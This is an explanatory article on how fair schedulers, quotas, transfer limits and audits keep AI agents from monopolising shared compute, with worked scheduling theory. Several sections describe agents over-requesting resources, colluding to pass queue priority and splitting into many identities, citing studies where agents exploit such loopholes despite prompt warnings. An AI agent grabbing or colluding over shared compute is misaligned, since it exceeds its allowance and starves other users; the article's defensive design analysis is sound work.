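# Preventing agents from monopolising shared compute: fair schedulers, quotas and audits of exchanged favours

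## Shared compute and the ways to capture it

A compute pool is a stock of processors and memory that several users share. Universities, companies and cloud providers pool machines because demand comes in bursts. A research group that needs forty processors on Monday may need none on Tuesday, and another group can use them in the meantime. For decades the users were people who submitted jobs and waited. A growing part of the demand now comes from agents, which here means programs, usually built around a language model, that request compute and act on their own. When the pool is full, an agent can try to get ahead in much the same ways a person can. It can ask for more than it needs, get another agent to move it up the queue, or queue under several names. If enough of these attempts succeed, a few agents hold nearly the whole pool while others cannot finish their work.

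In the spring of 2026, computing power was so scarce that large providers rationed it. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, published that April, reports that GitHub introduced new caps on its coding assistant, Copilot, Windsurf set daily and weekly quotas for its rival tool, and Anthropic changed its session limits. GitHub attributed its caps to rapid growth, high concurrency and intensive usage. The market eased later that year. According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, the hourly rent of Nvidia's B200, a chip for AI work, fell by 8.8 per cent between 8 and 24 November. Lower rents do little for agents already waiting, because the number of machines in a pool is fixed over a few hours, and queues can form even when compute is plentiful.

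### Queues, priority and idle machines

The scheduler is the program that decides whose job runs next and how much of the pool it gets. The simplest rule is first-come-first-served, where jobs run in order of arrival and wait if every processor is busy. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used engines for running language models, work this way. The rule ignores job size, so a ten-hour job that arrives one minute before a ten-minute job holds it up for almost ten hours.

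Providers sell priority, which lets a job pass others in the queue. The range that Lee and colleagues surveyed runs from dedicated processors at the top, through reserved throughput, a priority tier and a standard tier whose speed varies with the load, to discounted tiers for customers who can tolerate delay.

Priority in the queue does not affect a job that is already running, which keeps its processors until it ends unless the scheduler can preempt it. Preemption means stopping a running job and giving its processors to another. The stopped job must either save its state and resume later or start again from the beginning, so preemption wastes some work.

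Operators also want the machines busy whenever anyone has a use for them, a property engineers call work conservation. Giving each of four teams a fixed quarter of the pool fails this test as soon as one team has nothing to run while another is waiting. The usual remedy is to lend out the idle quarter, which its owner later recovers either by preempting the borrower's work or by waiting for it to finish. It can also be unclear whether a machine counts as busy. Lee and colleagues point out that some serving systems keep an agent's cached context in a processor's memory while the agent waits for an outside tool to return a result. This saves recomputation, but nobody else can use that memory during the wait.

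Each agent acts on behalf of an owner, which may be a person, a team or a company. One owner may run a single agent or a thousand, and an agent may start further agents to handle parts of its task. Cluster schedulers were developed for human users, when one account usually meant one person who would submit a limited number of jobs. A scheduler that gives every agent an equal share may therefore give far more compute to owners who run many agents.

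### Favours, and who pays for them

A favour is an act by which one agent improves another's access to compute. Some favours are harmless, and a small queue is enough to tell them apart. Suppose one processor serves three agents, K, L and M, in that order, and each has a job of two hours. K can help M in several ways:

| What K does | K finishes at hour | L finishes at hour | M finishes at hour |
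|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Hands M a result that halves M's job | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Swaps places with M | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Moves M ahead of L | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Handing over the result leaves nobody worse off. The swap delays K by four hours and doesn't affect L, but only because K's and M's jobs are equally long. If M's job took five hours, L would finish at hour 7. When K moves M ahead of L, K loses nothing, M finishes two hours earlier, and L, which had no say, finishes two hours later.

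What Lee and colleagues call slowdown is a measure of this kind of harm. It is the time a job spends waiting and running in the shared pool, divided by the time it would have taken alone. When M passes L, L's slowdown rises from 2 to 3 and M's falls from 3 to 2. The average finishing time in the queue stays at four hours, so an operator who watches only averages will see nothing wrong.

In a favour exchange, one agent does another a favour in return for an earlier or expected one. If K moves M ahead of L in the queue, and M later does the same for K, L is delayed twice. Even without an agreement, a habit of returning favours is enough to make K and M a coalition, a group of agents that act together for the group's benefit. A blanket ban on favours would stop this, but it would also forbid agents from handing over results to each other or making even swaps.

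### Three ways to capture a pool

**Over-requesting** is when an agent asks for more compute than its task needs and the scheduler grants it because it cannot measure the need. *You Only Align Once* (2026) gives an example, written as a test for language-model agents, in which two teams share 80 gigabytes of processor memory. Each team's agent may request its quota of 40, which the scheduler guarantees, or request 60 or more. If one agent requests 60 or more and the other keeps to its quota, the first gets 60 and the second gets the remaining 20, which is too little to load its model.

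Over-requesting can also waste a pool's capacity without any agent capturing it. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with 20 units of compute for five agents, each of which may request between 2 and 8. If the requests total more than 20, the server multiplies each one by (20/total)². If four agents ask for 4 and one asks for 8, the total is 24 and the multiplier is about 0.69. The greedy agent gets 5.6 units and the others get 2.8 each, whereas all five would have received 4 if they had each asked for 4. More than 3 units go to waste. If all five ask for 8, each receives only 2, and half the server's capacity is wasted. Huang and colleagues treat this as a separate failure from monopolisation because no agent comes out ahead, though both failures stem from the same incentive to over-request and differ only in how many agents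 act on it.

**Passing priority within a coalition.** Agents can capture shared compute without misstating anyone's needs if the rules let one agent improve another's place in the queue. In the GPU-queue experiment of Huang and colleagues, for example, an agent that has just finished a stage of its job may send another to the front while going to the back itself. Two agents that keep doing this for each other can alternate on the processor until their work is done, while an outsider may wait next in line the whole time. Each favour on its own looks like ordinary use of a permitted operation.

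**Splitting into many identities.** If the scheduler gives every agent an equal share, an owner gets more by running more agents. Lee and colleagues faced a version of this problem when choosing how to measure fairness. They compare an agent's progress with ideal processor sharing, an imaginary division in which every active task always holds an equal part of the machines. Each task starts with one "root" agent, and any agents the root spawns must divide the task's part among themselves.

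In a simple example, two owners each run one task on two shared machines. The first task has a single agent, and the second has a root agent and two helpers, all of them busy. Equal shares per agent would give the first task half a machine and the second one and a half. Equal shares per task would give each task one machine, so the helpers would bring no advantage. But the second owner could regain the advantage by submitting the three agents as separate tasks, each of which would get half a machine. Equal shares per owner would prevent this too, provided the scheduler knows which agents belong to whom and the owner cannot open more accounts.

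These routes are easy to combine. An owner with three identities can have them pass priority to one another and also use each to request too much compute.

### A formal definition of monopolisation

Huang and colleagues give monopolisation an exact meaning. In slightly condensed notation, it occurs over a period if there is a coalition $S$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in S} X_i}{R}\;\ge\;1-\epsilon ,$$

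while for at least one agent $j$ outside the coalition

$$X_j\;<\;C_j^{\star}.$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $X_i$ is all the compute that agent $i$ receives over the period, added up hour by hour; $X_j$ is the same total for the outsider.
- $R$ is the capacity available over the whole period, added up in the same way. The totals of all the agents together cannot exceed it.
- $\sum_{i\in S} X_i$ is the sum of the members' totals, so the fraction is the coalition's share of the pool.
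- $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is a small number, zero or slightly above it, that says how far short of the whole pool the coalition may fall. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the coalition must take at least 95 per cent.
- $C_j^{\star}$ is the least compute, added up over the whole period, with which agent $j$ can complete its task.

A coalition monopolises a pool when it takes at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of the available compute and someone outside it gets less than the minimum. Both conditions must hold, so two agents that use 98 per cent of a pool overnight while nobody else wants more have not monopolised it. A coalition can be a single agent.

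To test the definition on the small queue, suppose the processor is free for eight hours and K, L and M each need four, split into two runs of two hours. Each agent goes to the back of the queue after its first run. Without promotions, the runs go K, L, M, K, so K gets its four hours and L and M get only two each. No two agents together hold more than six of the eight hours, or 75 per cent, so for any small $\epsilon$ the definition doesn't hold and the pool is merely crowded. If K and M promote each other at every turn, the runs go K, M, K, M. The pair takes all eight hours, L gets none, and the definition holds even with $\epsilon = 0$.

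The definition has two weaknesses. It can miss real exclusion. In the memory example from *You Only Align Once*, the agent that takes 60 of 80 gigabytes holds 75 per cent, well short of "nearly all", but the other team cannot work. It can also flag legitimate scheduling. K, L and M together need twelve hours and only eight exist, so an operator might sensibly finish two jobs and leave the third for tomorrow, which would produce exactly the same totals as the coalition. The two inequalities measure only the final allocation, so telling a captured pool from an oversubscribed one requires a record of the requests and favours behind that allocation.

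### Defences, and the evidence for them

The main defences all work through the rules of the pool. A fair scheduler divides capacity by a formula, commonly max-min fairness, under which no agent's share can grow without shrinking that of an agent with an equal or smaller share. When the pool is full, an agent that inflates its request therefore gets no more than its fair share. A quota sets a limit on the compute an agent can use per period, or an amount it is entitled to, before the demand arises. Limits on transfers restrict which agents may pass priority to which others, or how often. A credit ledger records compute that an agent gives up now as a claim on compute later. An audit looks for suspicious patterns, such as two agents that promote only each other, in a log that the agents cannot alter.

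Huang and colleagues found that warnings and norms in the prompt were often not enough when agents still gained from exploitation. They recommend fairness enforcement, auditing and anti-collusion design instead. In their survey of agent security, *From Thinker to Society*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also see a gap in existing defences against risks that come from coordination between agents.

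Few studies directly test AI agents competing for a shared resource. Besides the two set-ups of Huang and colleagues and the memory dilemma, *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a game in which agents bid for parts of one resource of fixed capacity. The unit price is the sum of the bids divided by that capacity. In all these games, the compute is a number in a prompt or a program. They can show that agents will find and use a loophole when the rules contain one, but not how often this would happen on a working cluster.

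Most of the theory concerns human users, but a theorem about a scheduler also applies to programs if they fit its assumptions. Those assumptions need checking here, including whether participants can pass priority to each other or appear under several names. Simulations let researchers vary such conditions easily, but the researchers write the participants' behaviour themselves. Measurements of built systems show how much a fair scheduler reduces speed and throughput under a given load, usually with no one trying to cheat it. Of these kinds of evidence, only observation of running clusters shows how owners with real deadlines game the rules in practice, though an observer who sees a lopsided allocation can seldom be sure what caused it.

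## Theory: what fair schedulers guarantee against coalitions

The theorems on fair scheduling assume that each user of a cluster has a need, reports it to the scheduler truthfully or not, and wants as much useful compute as it can get.

### Filling shares from the bottom up

A scheduler computes a max-min fair division by water-filling, which means raising every user's share from zero at the same rate. A user's share stops rising when that user has all they asked for, and the other shares keep rising until the pool is empty.

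Suppose a pool has 24 processors, and users A, B, C and D ask for 3, 5, 10 and 20. The scheduler first gives each user 3, which uses 12 processors and satisfies A. It then gives B, C and D 2 more each, which uses another 6 and satisfies B. C and D split the last 6 and end with 8 each. D would still get 8 if it asked for 200.

If A asks for 10 processors, the scheduler gives B its 5 and A, C and D 6⅓ each. But A can use only 3, so it gains nothing, while C and D each lose 1⅔. With one resource and one round, max-min fairness is strategyproof, because each user either already has what it needs or has a share that a bigger request would not raise.

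Many processors run one job at a time, so a scheduler cannot pour them out like water. Weighted fair queueing imitates the ideal division by working out when each job would finish under it, and then running the job with the earliest finish time. For the $k$-th job of user $i$, the finish time is

$$F_i^k=\max\{F_i^{k-1},\,V(a_i^k)\}+\frac{L_i^k}{w_i}.$$

Here $L_i^k$ is the length of the job, $w_i$ is the user's weight and $a_i^k$ is the job's arrival time. $V$ is a virtual clock that runs more slowly when more users have work waiting. It shows how much compute a user of weight 1 with constant demand would have received so far.

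For example, users P and Q have equal weight, and all their jobs are waiting from the start. P's jobs take four hours each and Q's take one. P's finish times are 4, 8, 12 and so on, and Q's are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. The scheduler runs three of Q's jobs and then, in either order, P's first job and Q's fourth. After eight hours, each user has had four hours of compute. If Q submits a hundred jobs at once, their finish times run up to 100 and P's jobs keep their places, so Q gains nothing by flooding the queue.

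The maximum in the formula stops a user from saving up. After a week away, its next job starts from the current reading of the clock, with no claim for the idle week. (Credit schemes such as Karma deliberately change this.)

The formula also needs a job's length before it has run, and a user can understate that length. A variant called start-time fair queueing instead ranks jobs by start time, which depends on the length of the same user's previous job. The scheduler can measure that length once the previous job has run. *Multi-resource fairness* (Bonald and Roberts, 2018) adapts this variant to several resources.

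### Several resources at once

A job usually needs both processors and memory, so a fair share of one is useless without the other. Ghodsi and colleagues proposed Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) for this case in 2011. A user's dominant resource is the one its tasks use most, measured as a fraction of the pool's total supply of that resource. DRF applies max-min fairness to users' shares of their dominant resources.

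Metin (2025), in *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness*, works through the original example, a cluster with 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory. One user's tasks each need 1 CPU and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so its dominant resource is memory. The other user's tasks need 3 CPUs and 1 GB, and its dominant resource is CPU, at 1/3 per task. The scheduler always serves whoever has the smaller dominant share:

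| Next task goes to | Memory-heavy user's share | CPU-heavy user's share |
|---|---|---|
| CPU-heavy user | 0 | 1/3 |
| Memory-heavy user | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| Memory-heavy user | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| CPU-heavy user | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| Memory-heavy user | 2/3 | 2/3 |

At that point all 9 CPUs are busy and 4 GB of memory remain. The memory-heavy user runs three tasks and the CPU-heavy user runs two. With half the cluster each, they could have run 2¼ and 1½, so both do better in the pool, which is the property called the sharing incentive.

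Suppose the memory-heavy user now falsely claims to need 2 CPUs per task instead of 1. If tasks are divisible, DRF gives it 2¼ tasks and the other user 1½, the same as they would have had from the split. The false claim uses up the CPUs sooner, so both users run fewer tasks than they would if the user had told the truth.

Bonald and Roberts (2014), in *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance through Proportional Fairness*, give a short general proof that a user cannot gain by lying. They compare the filling process with and without the lie. If the liar's share stops rising earlier than it would have without the lie, the liar gets less of its dominant resource. If it stops later, the other users get at least as much as they would have of the resource that limited the liar when it was truthful, and less of that resource remains for the liar.

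### A rule under which lying pays

Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of users' progress. Like DRF, it offers the sharing incentive, and it often uses a cluster better, but a user can cheat it.

In an example from Bonald and Roberts, two jobs share two resources. To run at full speed, job 1 needs half of resource 1 and all of resource 2, while job 2 needs all of resource 1 and half of resource 2. If these needs are reported accurately, each job runs at 2/3 of full speed under proportional fairness. Overstating job 1's need for resource 1 as two-thirds raises its speed to 3/4 and lowers job 2's to 1/2. The overstatement makes resource 1 the only bottleneck, so proportional fairness splits it equally, and job 1 needs less of its half than was reported. Under DRF, the same overstatement would slow both jobs to 3/5.

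A false claim helps a job only if it is the right size. If job 1 claims all of resource 1, both jobs drop to 1/2. Whether the claim helps also depends on which other jobs are running. In their 2018 paper, Bonald and Roberts add a second rival identical to job 2, and the claim that previously helped job 1 now cuts it from 2/3 to 1/2. They conclude that strategyproofness matters little in a working cluster, where jobs come and go and nobody knows which ones are running at any moment.

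That conclusion is weaker than a theorem. Bonald and Roberts found no winning strategy under changing demand, so they treated all the rules they compared as equally strategyproof. Their argument also assumes that users don't know each other's needs. People rarely watch a queue closely enough to exploit it, but an agent that can read the queue before each request, or a coalition whose members share their requirements, knows much more about what others need.

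### Coalitions in a single round

Strategyproofness concerns one liar at a time. For coalitions it helps to have DRF as a formula, and Metin credits Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, whose paper *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* appeared in 2012, with putting it in that form. Let $d_{ir}$ be user $i$'s need for resource $r$, scaled so that its need for its dominant resource is 1. Every user then receives the same dominant share,

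$$x=\frac{1}{\max_r\sum_i d_{ir}} .$$

In the cluster with 9 CPUs, the scaled needs add up to 1½ for CPU and 1⅙ for memory, so $x$ is 2/3.

The formula leads to a proof that DRF is group-strategyproof in a strong sense, since no coalition can help one member by misreporting without hurting another:

1. Suppose a coalition lies and the common share becomes $x'$. No member can make use of more than $x'$, because that is the most it receives of its dominant resource. A member can therefore gain only if $x'$ is larger than $x$.
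2. Consider a resource that was full when everyone told the truth. Each outsider now receives more of it than before.
3. A member that has lost nothing must hold at least as much of this resource as before, and a member that has gained must hold more.
4. Together they would use more of the resource than exists, so the gain is impossible.

The proof assumes that users need resources in fixed proportions, that every user needs some of every resource, and that compute can be divided into arbitrarily small parts. Real jobs violate all three assumptions. Some need no graphics processor, for instance, and tasks come in whole numbers. Metin reports an adversarial strategy that makes DRF give extra resources to users who inflate their demands. Strategyproofness usually means that users can't get more work done by misreporting their needs, so extra resources don't necessarily violate it. But if a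 user can pass the surplus to a friend, the friend can use it to get more work done.

The single-round theorems leave out, among other things, agents passing compute to each other. In the pool of 24 processors, A needed 3, asked for 10 and received 6⅓, so it had 3⅓ it could not use. If A gives those to D, D has 9⅔ processors instead of 8, while C has 6⅓ instead of 8. The coalition of A and D gains the 1⅔ processors that C loses, simply because A over-reported, even though the rule is strategyproof. The agents in Huang and colleagues' GPU queue could do much the same with their places in line.

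The theorems also don't cover side payments. C could request nothing, which would raise D's share from 8 processors to 16, and D could repay C with money or later favours. Both would be better off if D's work is valuable enough. This deal harms nobody, because in a single round with one resource, a smaller request never reduces anyone else's share. Transfers of compute after the allocation are therefore a greater monopolisation risk than payments for requesting less.

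### Repeated rounds

A scheduler that applies max-min fairness afresh in every round has no memory, and users who need compute often can end up far ahead. Dynamic max-min fairness corrects this by levelling the users' running totals instead of their shares in the current round. The memory gives users something new to manipulate. Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos (2022), in *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands*, illustrate this with an example from Freeman and colleagues, in which 8 units are available in each of three rounds:

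| User | Rounds in which it wants all 8 units | Receives if all are truthful | Receives if user 1 asks for nothing in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 | 0 + 4 + 6 = 10 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

User 1 sits out round 1, so it enters round 2 with a total of zero and gets more compute in that round, while user 3 gets less. In round 3, user 1 recovers most of the compute it gave up, because user 2 is now ahead. User 2 also gains, although it did nothing. As a coalition, users 1 and 2 go from 18 units to 20, and user 3 loses a third of its compute. A scheduler without memory would have given the three users 12, 8 and 4 units.

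For a single resource, Fikioris and colleagues prove that a coalition under this rule can never increase its total by over-reporting, over any number of rounds. They also prove that under-reporting can increase the total, but that no misreport can more than double it. For one user acting alone with equal weights, the limit is a factor of 3/2, and they construct cases in which a lone user gains a factor close to $\sqrt2$, about 1.41.

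The limit of 2 comes from adding up the gains of all users whose running totals are higher with the lies than without them. This sum cannot grow in a round where the coalition is truthful, and in a round where it under-reports, the sum grows by at most what the coalition would have received if it had been honest. Over all rounds, the sum therefore cannot exceed the coalition's honest total, so the coalition can at most double that total. The limit for a lone liar is lower because some other user always gains at least as much, which leaves the liar at most half the sum. This argument does not carry over to coalitions, because the other user may be a member.

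The cheating is risky because user 1 had to know what the others would want in rounds 2 and 3. If no further demand had arrived, it would have given up 4 units for nothing. A lone user also can't keep repeating the trick at the same rate. If the total it would receive by being honest grows steadily, the times at which it can pull ahead of that total by a given factor, after falling behind in between, must grow exponentially. For a lead of 25 per cent, these times grow at least as fast as the powers of 1.5.

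The results on over-reporting assume that a user benefits in each round only from the compute it receives itself, up to its own need. This assumption matters for agents because if coalition members can hand compute to each other, the example of A and D applies again and they can gain by over-reporting. The theorem covers coalitions that coordinate their reports to the scheduler, but not those that also trade the compute they receive.

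With several resources, the limits are much looser. Fikioris and colleagues show that a lone user can multiply its benefit by up to $1+\rho$. For users of equal weight, $\rho$ is the largest ratio of the user's need for any resource to a rival's need for that resource. If the user needs ten times as much memory as a rival for the same progress, the factor can be as high as 11. They also prove that no smaller limit holds. If some users don't need some resources, a user can even benefit from over-reporting.

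The large factors by which a user can gain from lying are a poor guide to the harm. In a simplified version of the worst case, user 1 needs one unit of a resource per unit of work in the first round and its rival needs only a tenth. In the second round, user 1 needs 0.01 and the rival needs 1. If both report honestly, the scheduler keeps them level in both rounds and each completes about one unit of work. If user 1 stays out of the first round, each completes ten, so the lie corrects a bad schedule and benefits both users. Fikioris and colleagues offer no comparable limit for coalitions in pools with several resources, and most clusters are pools of this kind.

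### A floor for the honest user

Under all these theorems, users gain little or nothing by cheating. An operator may care more about guaranteeing an honest user some stated minimum whatever the others do. Neither guarantee implies the other. When A asked for 10 processors and used 3, it gained nothing, yet C lost 1⅔. When A passed its surplus to D, the pair gained, but C still had more than its equal share of 6 processors, a quarter of the pool. Max-min fairness guarantees every user at least its equal share, or its whole request if that is smaller, against any coalition. If the guaranteed amount covers the minimum each task needs, it rules out monopolisation as Huang and colleagues define it.

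The dynamic rule does not guarantee a floor in each round, because a user with a high running total may get nothing. Fikioris and colleagues show that a scheduler can restore the floor by reserving part or all of every user's equal share in each round, without changing the limits on cheating.

An equal share of every round is little use to someone who occasionally needs the whole machine. For such users, theorists compare what a scheduler guarantees with the user's *ideal utility*, the value the user would get from having the whole machine in the $1/n$ of rounds when their work is worth most, where $n$ is the number of users. With 10 users and 1,000 rounds, that is 100 rounds.

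No scheduler can promise everyone all of this, even if nobody lies. Suppose each of the 10 users has a valuable job in a random tenth of the rounds, and the job is lost if it does not run at once. Nobody has a valuable job in about 35 per cent of the rounds, so at most 651 rounds can be useful, or 65 per user instead of 100. As the number of users grows, the achievable fraction falls to $1-1/e$, about 0.63. The question is how close to this ceiling a scheduler that does not use payments can bring a user when all the others conspire against that user.

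Fikioris, Banerjee and Tardos (2023), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Allocation via Dynamic Max-min Fairness*, analyse a rule that gives each round to whichever requester has won least often. With $n$ users holding equal shares, a user that asks only in its best $1/n$ of rounds gets at least $1/(2-1/n)$ of its ideal utility, or 53 per cent with ten users. A round is blocked if the user would not have won it by asking. With ten users, the others can block at most nine rounds for each round the user wins, which limits them to 47 per cent of all rounds. They also have to block indiscriminately, because they cannot foresee when the user's good jobs will come.

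In large pools the guarantee can be much better. If the value of a user's work is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, a user with a fiftieth of the pool can secure 80 per cent of its ideal utility by asking in a fifth of the rounds. Fikioris and colleagues prove that the guarantee shrinks when a user's needs in one round reveal its needs in the next, because the others can then block only the rounds that matter to it. An agent that runs the same heavy job every night, for example, would be easy to block in this way.

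Other mechanisms charge users in artificial credits. Repeated auctions in which the highest bidder pays its bid guarantee 59 per cent, and no fixed bidding strategy can guarantee more than 60 per cent in them. *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (Lin, Fikioris and colleagues, 2026) reaches 62.5 per cent with a simpler mechanism. Each user either requests a round or doesn't, and the scheduler picks a winner at random from those who do. If $k$ users request the round, the winner pays $\tfrac{8}{3}\cdot\tfrac{k}{k+1}$ credits from a budget equal to its fair share of the rounds. The price rises from 1⅓ credits for a sole requester to nearly 2⅔ when many users request the round.

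Suppose that everyone in a large pool except one honest user belongs to a coalition, and that $m$ members request every round just to block that user. The coalition spends $\tfrac{8}{3}\cdot\tfrac{m}{m+1}$ credits in most rounds, so its budget lasts for a fraction $\tfrac{3}{8}\cdot\tfrac{m+1}{m}$ of the time. During that time the honest user loses $\tfrac{m}{m+1}$ of its requests. Overall, it therefore loses 3/8 of its requests and keeps 5/8 for every $m \geq 1$, because using more members blocks the user more often but exhausts the credits sooner. Lin and colleagues prove that no other attack does better, apart from an error that vanishes over many rounds.

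All these models assume that a job is worthless unless it runs immediately, which is rarely true of compute. *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* (Lin, Onyeze and colleagues, 2026) models jobs that wait in a queue and expire at random. In every period, each user reports how many high-value jobs it has, meaning jobs in the top $1/n$ of its own range. The scheduler picks at random among users who report at least one.

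The scheduler keeps reports in check with a set of accounts, one for each ordered pair of users. For each pair, it estimates how much the first user's report reduces the service that the second can expect. It simulates the future twice with the same random draws, once with the actual report and once with a report typical of an honest user, until the two simulations coincide. It adds the resulting difference in the second user's service to the pair's account. A user whose debt to anyone passes a limit must report zero until the debt falls below it. Honest reports do no harm on average, so an honest user rarely reaches the limit.

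An honest user gets the largest fraction of ideal utility that any scheduler could guarantee every user, minus a loss that grows roughly with $\sqrt{nT}$ over $T$ periods. The fraction is at least 63 per cent and approaches 100 as expiry becomes rare. By contrast, a plain lottery among 200 users, with a 10 per cent chance of expiry in each period, might complete only one in twenty jobs for a user who has valuable work once in 200 periods.

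The loss term matters over short runs. With 10 users and 10,000 periods, each user can hope for 1,000 periods of service, and $\sqrt{nT}$ is about 316, before constants and logarithms. Over a million periods, it falls to about 3 per cent of each user's hoped-for service. The guarantee also concerns average value and assumes that the values of separate jobs add up, so it doesn't help in the memory dilemma of *You Only Align Once*, where an agent can do nothing with less than the 40 gigabytes its model needs.

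A guaranteed minimum share withstands collusion better than a guarantee that users can't gain by cheating. The minimum holds however the other users behave, including when coalition members pay each other or hand over rounds they have won. It fails if the rules let a member move an ally past the honest user in the queue, because the scheduler is then no longer applying the rule the theorem describes. It also weakens if one owner can register under many names, because the minimum depends on the number of users.

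### The price of strategyproofness

Protecting a scheduler against lying rules out some allocations that would get more work done. With $m$ types of resource, the total work done under DRF can be as little as $1/m$ of the most that any allocation could achieve. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah showed that no rule can guarantee a larger fraction if it is strategyproof, or offers the sharing incentive, or is envy-free, meaning that nobody would prefer another user's allocation.

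*The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (Lou and Luo, 2026) uses a less demanding benchmark, the highest total among allocations that offer the sharing incentive and are envy-free. In its example, three users with scaled needs of (1, 2/5), (1, 1/5) and (1/5, 1) share two resources. DRF gives each user 5/11, a total of 1.36. An allocation of 1/3, 0.51 and 0.76 meets both fairness conditions and totals 1.61, about 18 per cent more. The first user, who gets the smallest share, is the one whose needs overlap most with the others'.

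For two resources, Lou and Luo found a strategyproof rule that almost closes this gap. The fair optimum is at most $1+1/n$ times the rule's total for $n$ users, so with 100 users the loss is at most about 1 per cent. For the best earlier rule, the factor was about 1.27 in large pools. The new rule starts from the fair optimum and adds a correction that removes any single user's incentive to shift the balance. The proof covers only users acting alone, so it does not rule out two users shifting the balance together.

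With $m \geq 3$ resources, any strategyproof rule that offers the sharing incentive has a worst case in which its total is only $1/m$ of the fair optimum, and choosing allocations at random does not help. Fithian, Niazadeh and Nuti independently proved the case of three resources. In the worst case, a pool that shares processors, memory and network bandwidth therefore gets a third of the work it could fairly have had. Group-strategyproof rules do no better, because they must also resist manipulation by a single agent. These are worst cases over all possible mixtures of jobs, and the throughput that operators lose in practice has to be measured.

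## Theory: quotas, multiple identities and limits on passing priority

Quotas are simple to run because the operator needs little more than a counter for each account. How well they work depends on how well the operator knows who controls each account.

### Caps, token buckets and borrowed quotas

The simplest quota is a hard cap. Suppose four owners share four processors, which supply 96 processor-hours a day, and each owner may use up to 24. If two owners have no work that day, 48 processor-hours go to waste even if the other two have jobs waiting. But nobody can take more than a quarter of the day's capacity, and the pool can supply every owner's full 24 hours because the caps add up to its total capacity. An operator that sets higher caps wastes less but can no longer guarantee either. A daily cap also doesn't control when owners use their hours, so one owner could occupy all four processors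 from midnight until six and keep everyone else waiting.

A token bucket is an allowance that refills at a fixed rate up to a maximum and is drawn down by running jobs. With a refill rate of $r$ and a maximum of $b$, an owner can use at most $b+rt$ over any $t$ hours. If the bucket gains one processor-hour per hour and holds up to 8, the limit is 32 processor-hours in a day and 176 in a week. Owners with uneven work can save a little for a busy afternoon, and the limit protects other owners from sustained overuse. However, an owner gains nothing while the bucket is full, and machines stand idle when the owners with work have used up their allowances.

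Under a guaranteed quota that others may borrow, each owner is entitled to one processor, and the scheduler lends it out when the owner isn't using it. This wastes the least capacity, but the protection depends on how the owner gets the processor back. Suppose the owner needs it when a borrower is seven hours into a ten-hour job. If the scheduler lets the job finish, the owner waits three hours. If the scheduler preempts the job and the job has not saved its state, the borrower loses seven hours of work. Borrowers can exploit the first policy by running long jobs on other people's processors, and owners can exploit preemption by reclaiming a processor for a trivial task to destroy a rival's work. A notice period, such as an hour, limits both abuses if jobs can save their state in that time.

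### Counting agents and counting owners

Suppose owner X runs one agent and owner Y runs nine. If every agent has the same quota and uses it, Y gets 90 per cent of the pool. Fernandez (2026) generalises this in *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems*. With equal shares per agent, an owner of $m$ out of $N$ agents receives $m/N$ of the compute, which approaches the whole pool as the owner adds agents.

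A scheduler that ignores ownership cannot correct this. One owner with nine agents may send exactly the same requests as nine owners with one agent each, and for nine separate owners 90 per cent would be the right share. Fernandez compares four mechanisms, two of which use information about ownership:

| Mechanism | Rule | Y's share when all ten agents are busy |
|---|---|---|
| M1, per-agent token bucket | First come, first served, until an agent has used its quota | 90% |
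| M2, round robin | Agents take turns, and those with no quota left drop out | 90% |
| M3, rate limit per owner | All of an owner's agents draw on one quota, equal for every owner | 50% |
| M4, weighted fair queueing | Each agent of an owner with $m$ agents has weight $1/m$ | 50% in the long run |

Despite its name, M1 is a hard cap by Fernandez's definition, because the allowance does not refill. It gives the same totals as M2 once every agent has used up its quota, but under M1 an agent that arrives early can run all its work before the others start. Under M2, every busy agent stays within one turn of an equal share.

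Like other hard caps, M3 can waste capacity. If the pool can run 100 jobs and X wants only 10, Y must stop at 50, and capacity for 40 jobs goes unused. Fernandez claims that no owner's share can exceed $1/M$ under this mechanism, where $M$ is the number of owners. This is true for shares of the pool's capacity, but Fernandez defines shares as fractions of the work done, and in this example Y has done 50 of the 60 jobs, or 83 per cent.

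M4 would let Y use the spare capacity, but its weights depend on how many agents an owner has, including idle ones. If only three of Y's nine agents have work, their combined weight is 1/3 against X's 1, so Y gets only a quarter of the pool. The scheduler can avoid this by counting only busy agents, or by dividing the pool among owners first and then among each owner's agents.

Fernandez also simulated the first three mechanisms over 500 steps, with three owners, one of them an adversary. Against four honest agents, eight adversarial agents took two-thirds of the pool under M1 and M2 and one-third under M3. As the adversary went from one agent to sixteen, its share rose from 20 to 80 per cent under M1 and M2 but stayed within 0.0002 of a third under M3. The simulation follows the same rules as the theorems, so its close agreement with them mainly shows that the program is correct. Dividing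 the pool by number of agents can also hurt an owner who runs few of them, since the adversary got only 20 per cent with one agent, when an equal division among owners would have given it a third.

### When the scheduler does not know the owner

Fernandez assumes a fixed population of agents and a stable record of who owns them. If an owner can open more accounts, a quota per owner becomes a quota per account and no longer prevents monopoly. In a pool with ten owners, one that opens nine extra accounts raises its share from 10 per cent to 10/19, or 53 per cent. The first extra account adds 8.2 percentage points and the ninth only 2.6, so even a modest registration charge can limit how many accounts an owner opens. But a charge high enough to make a second account unprofitable may also keep out honest owners with little work.

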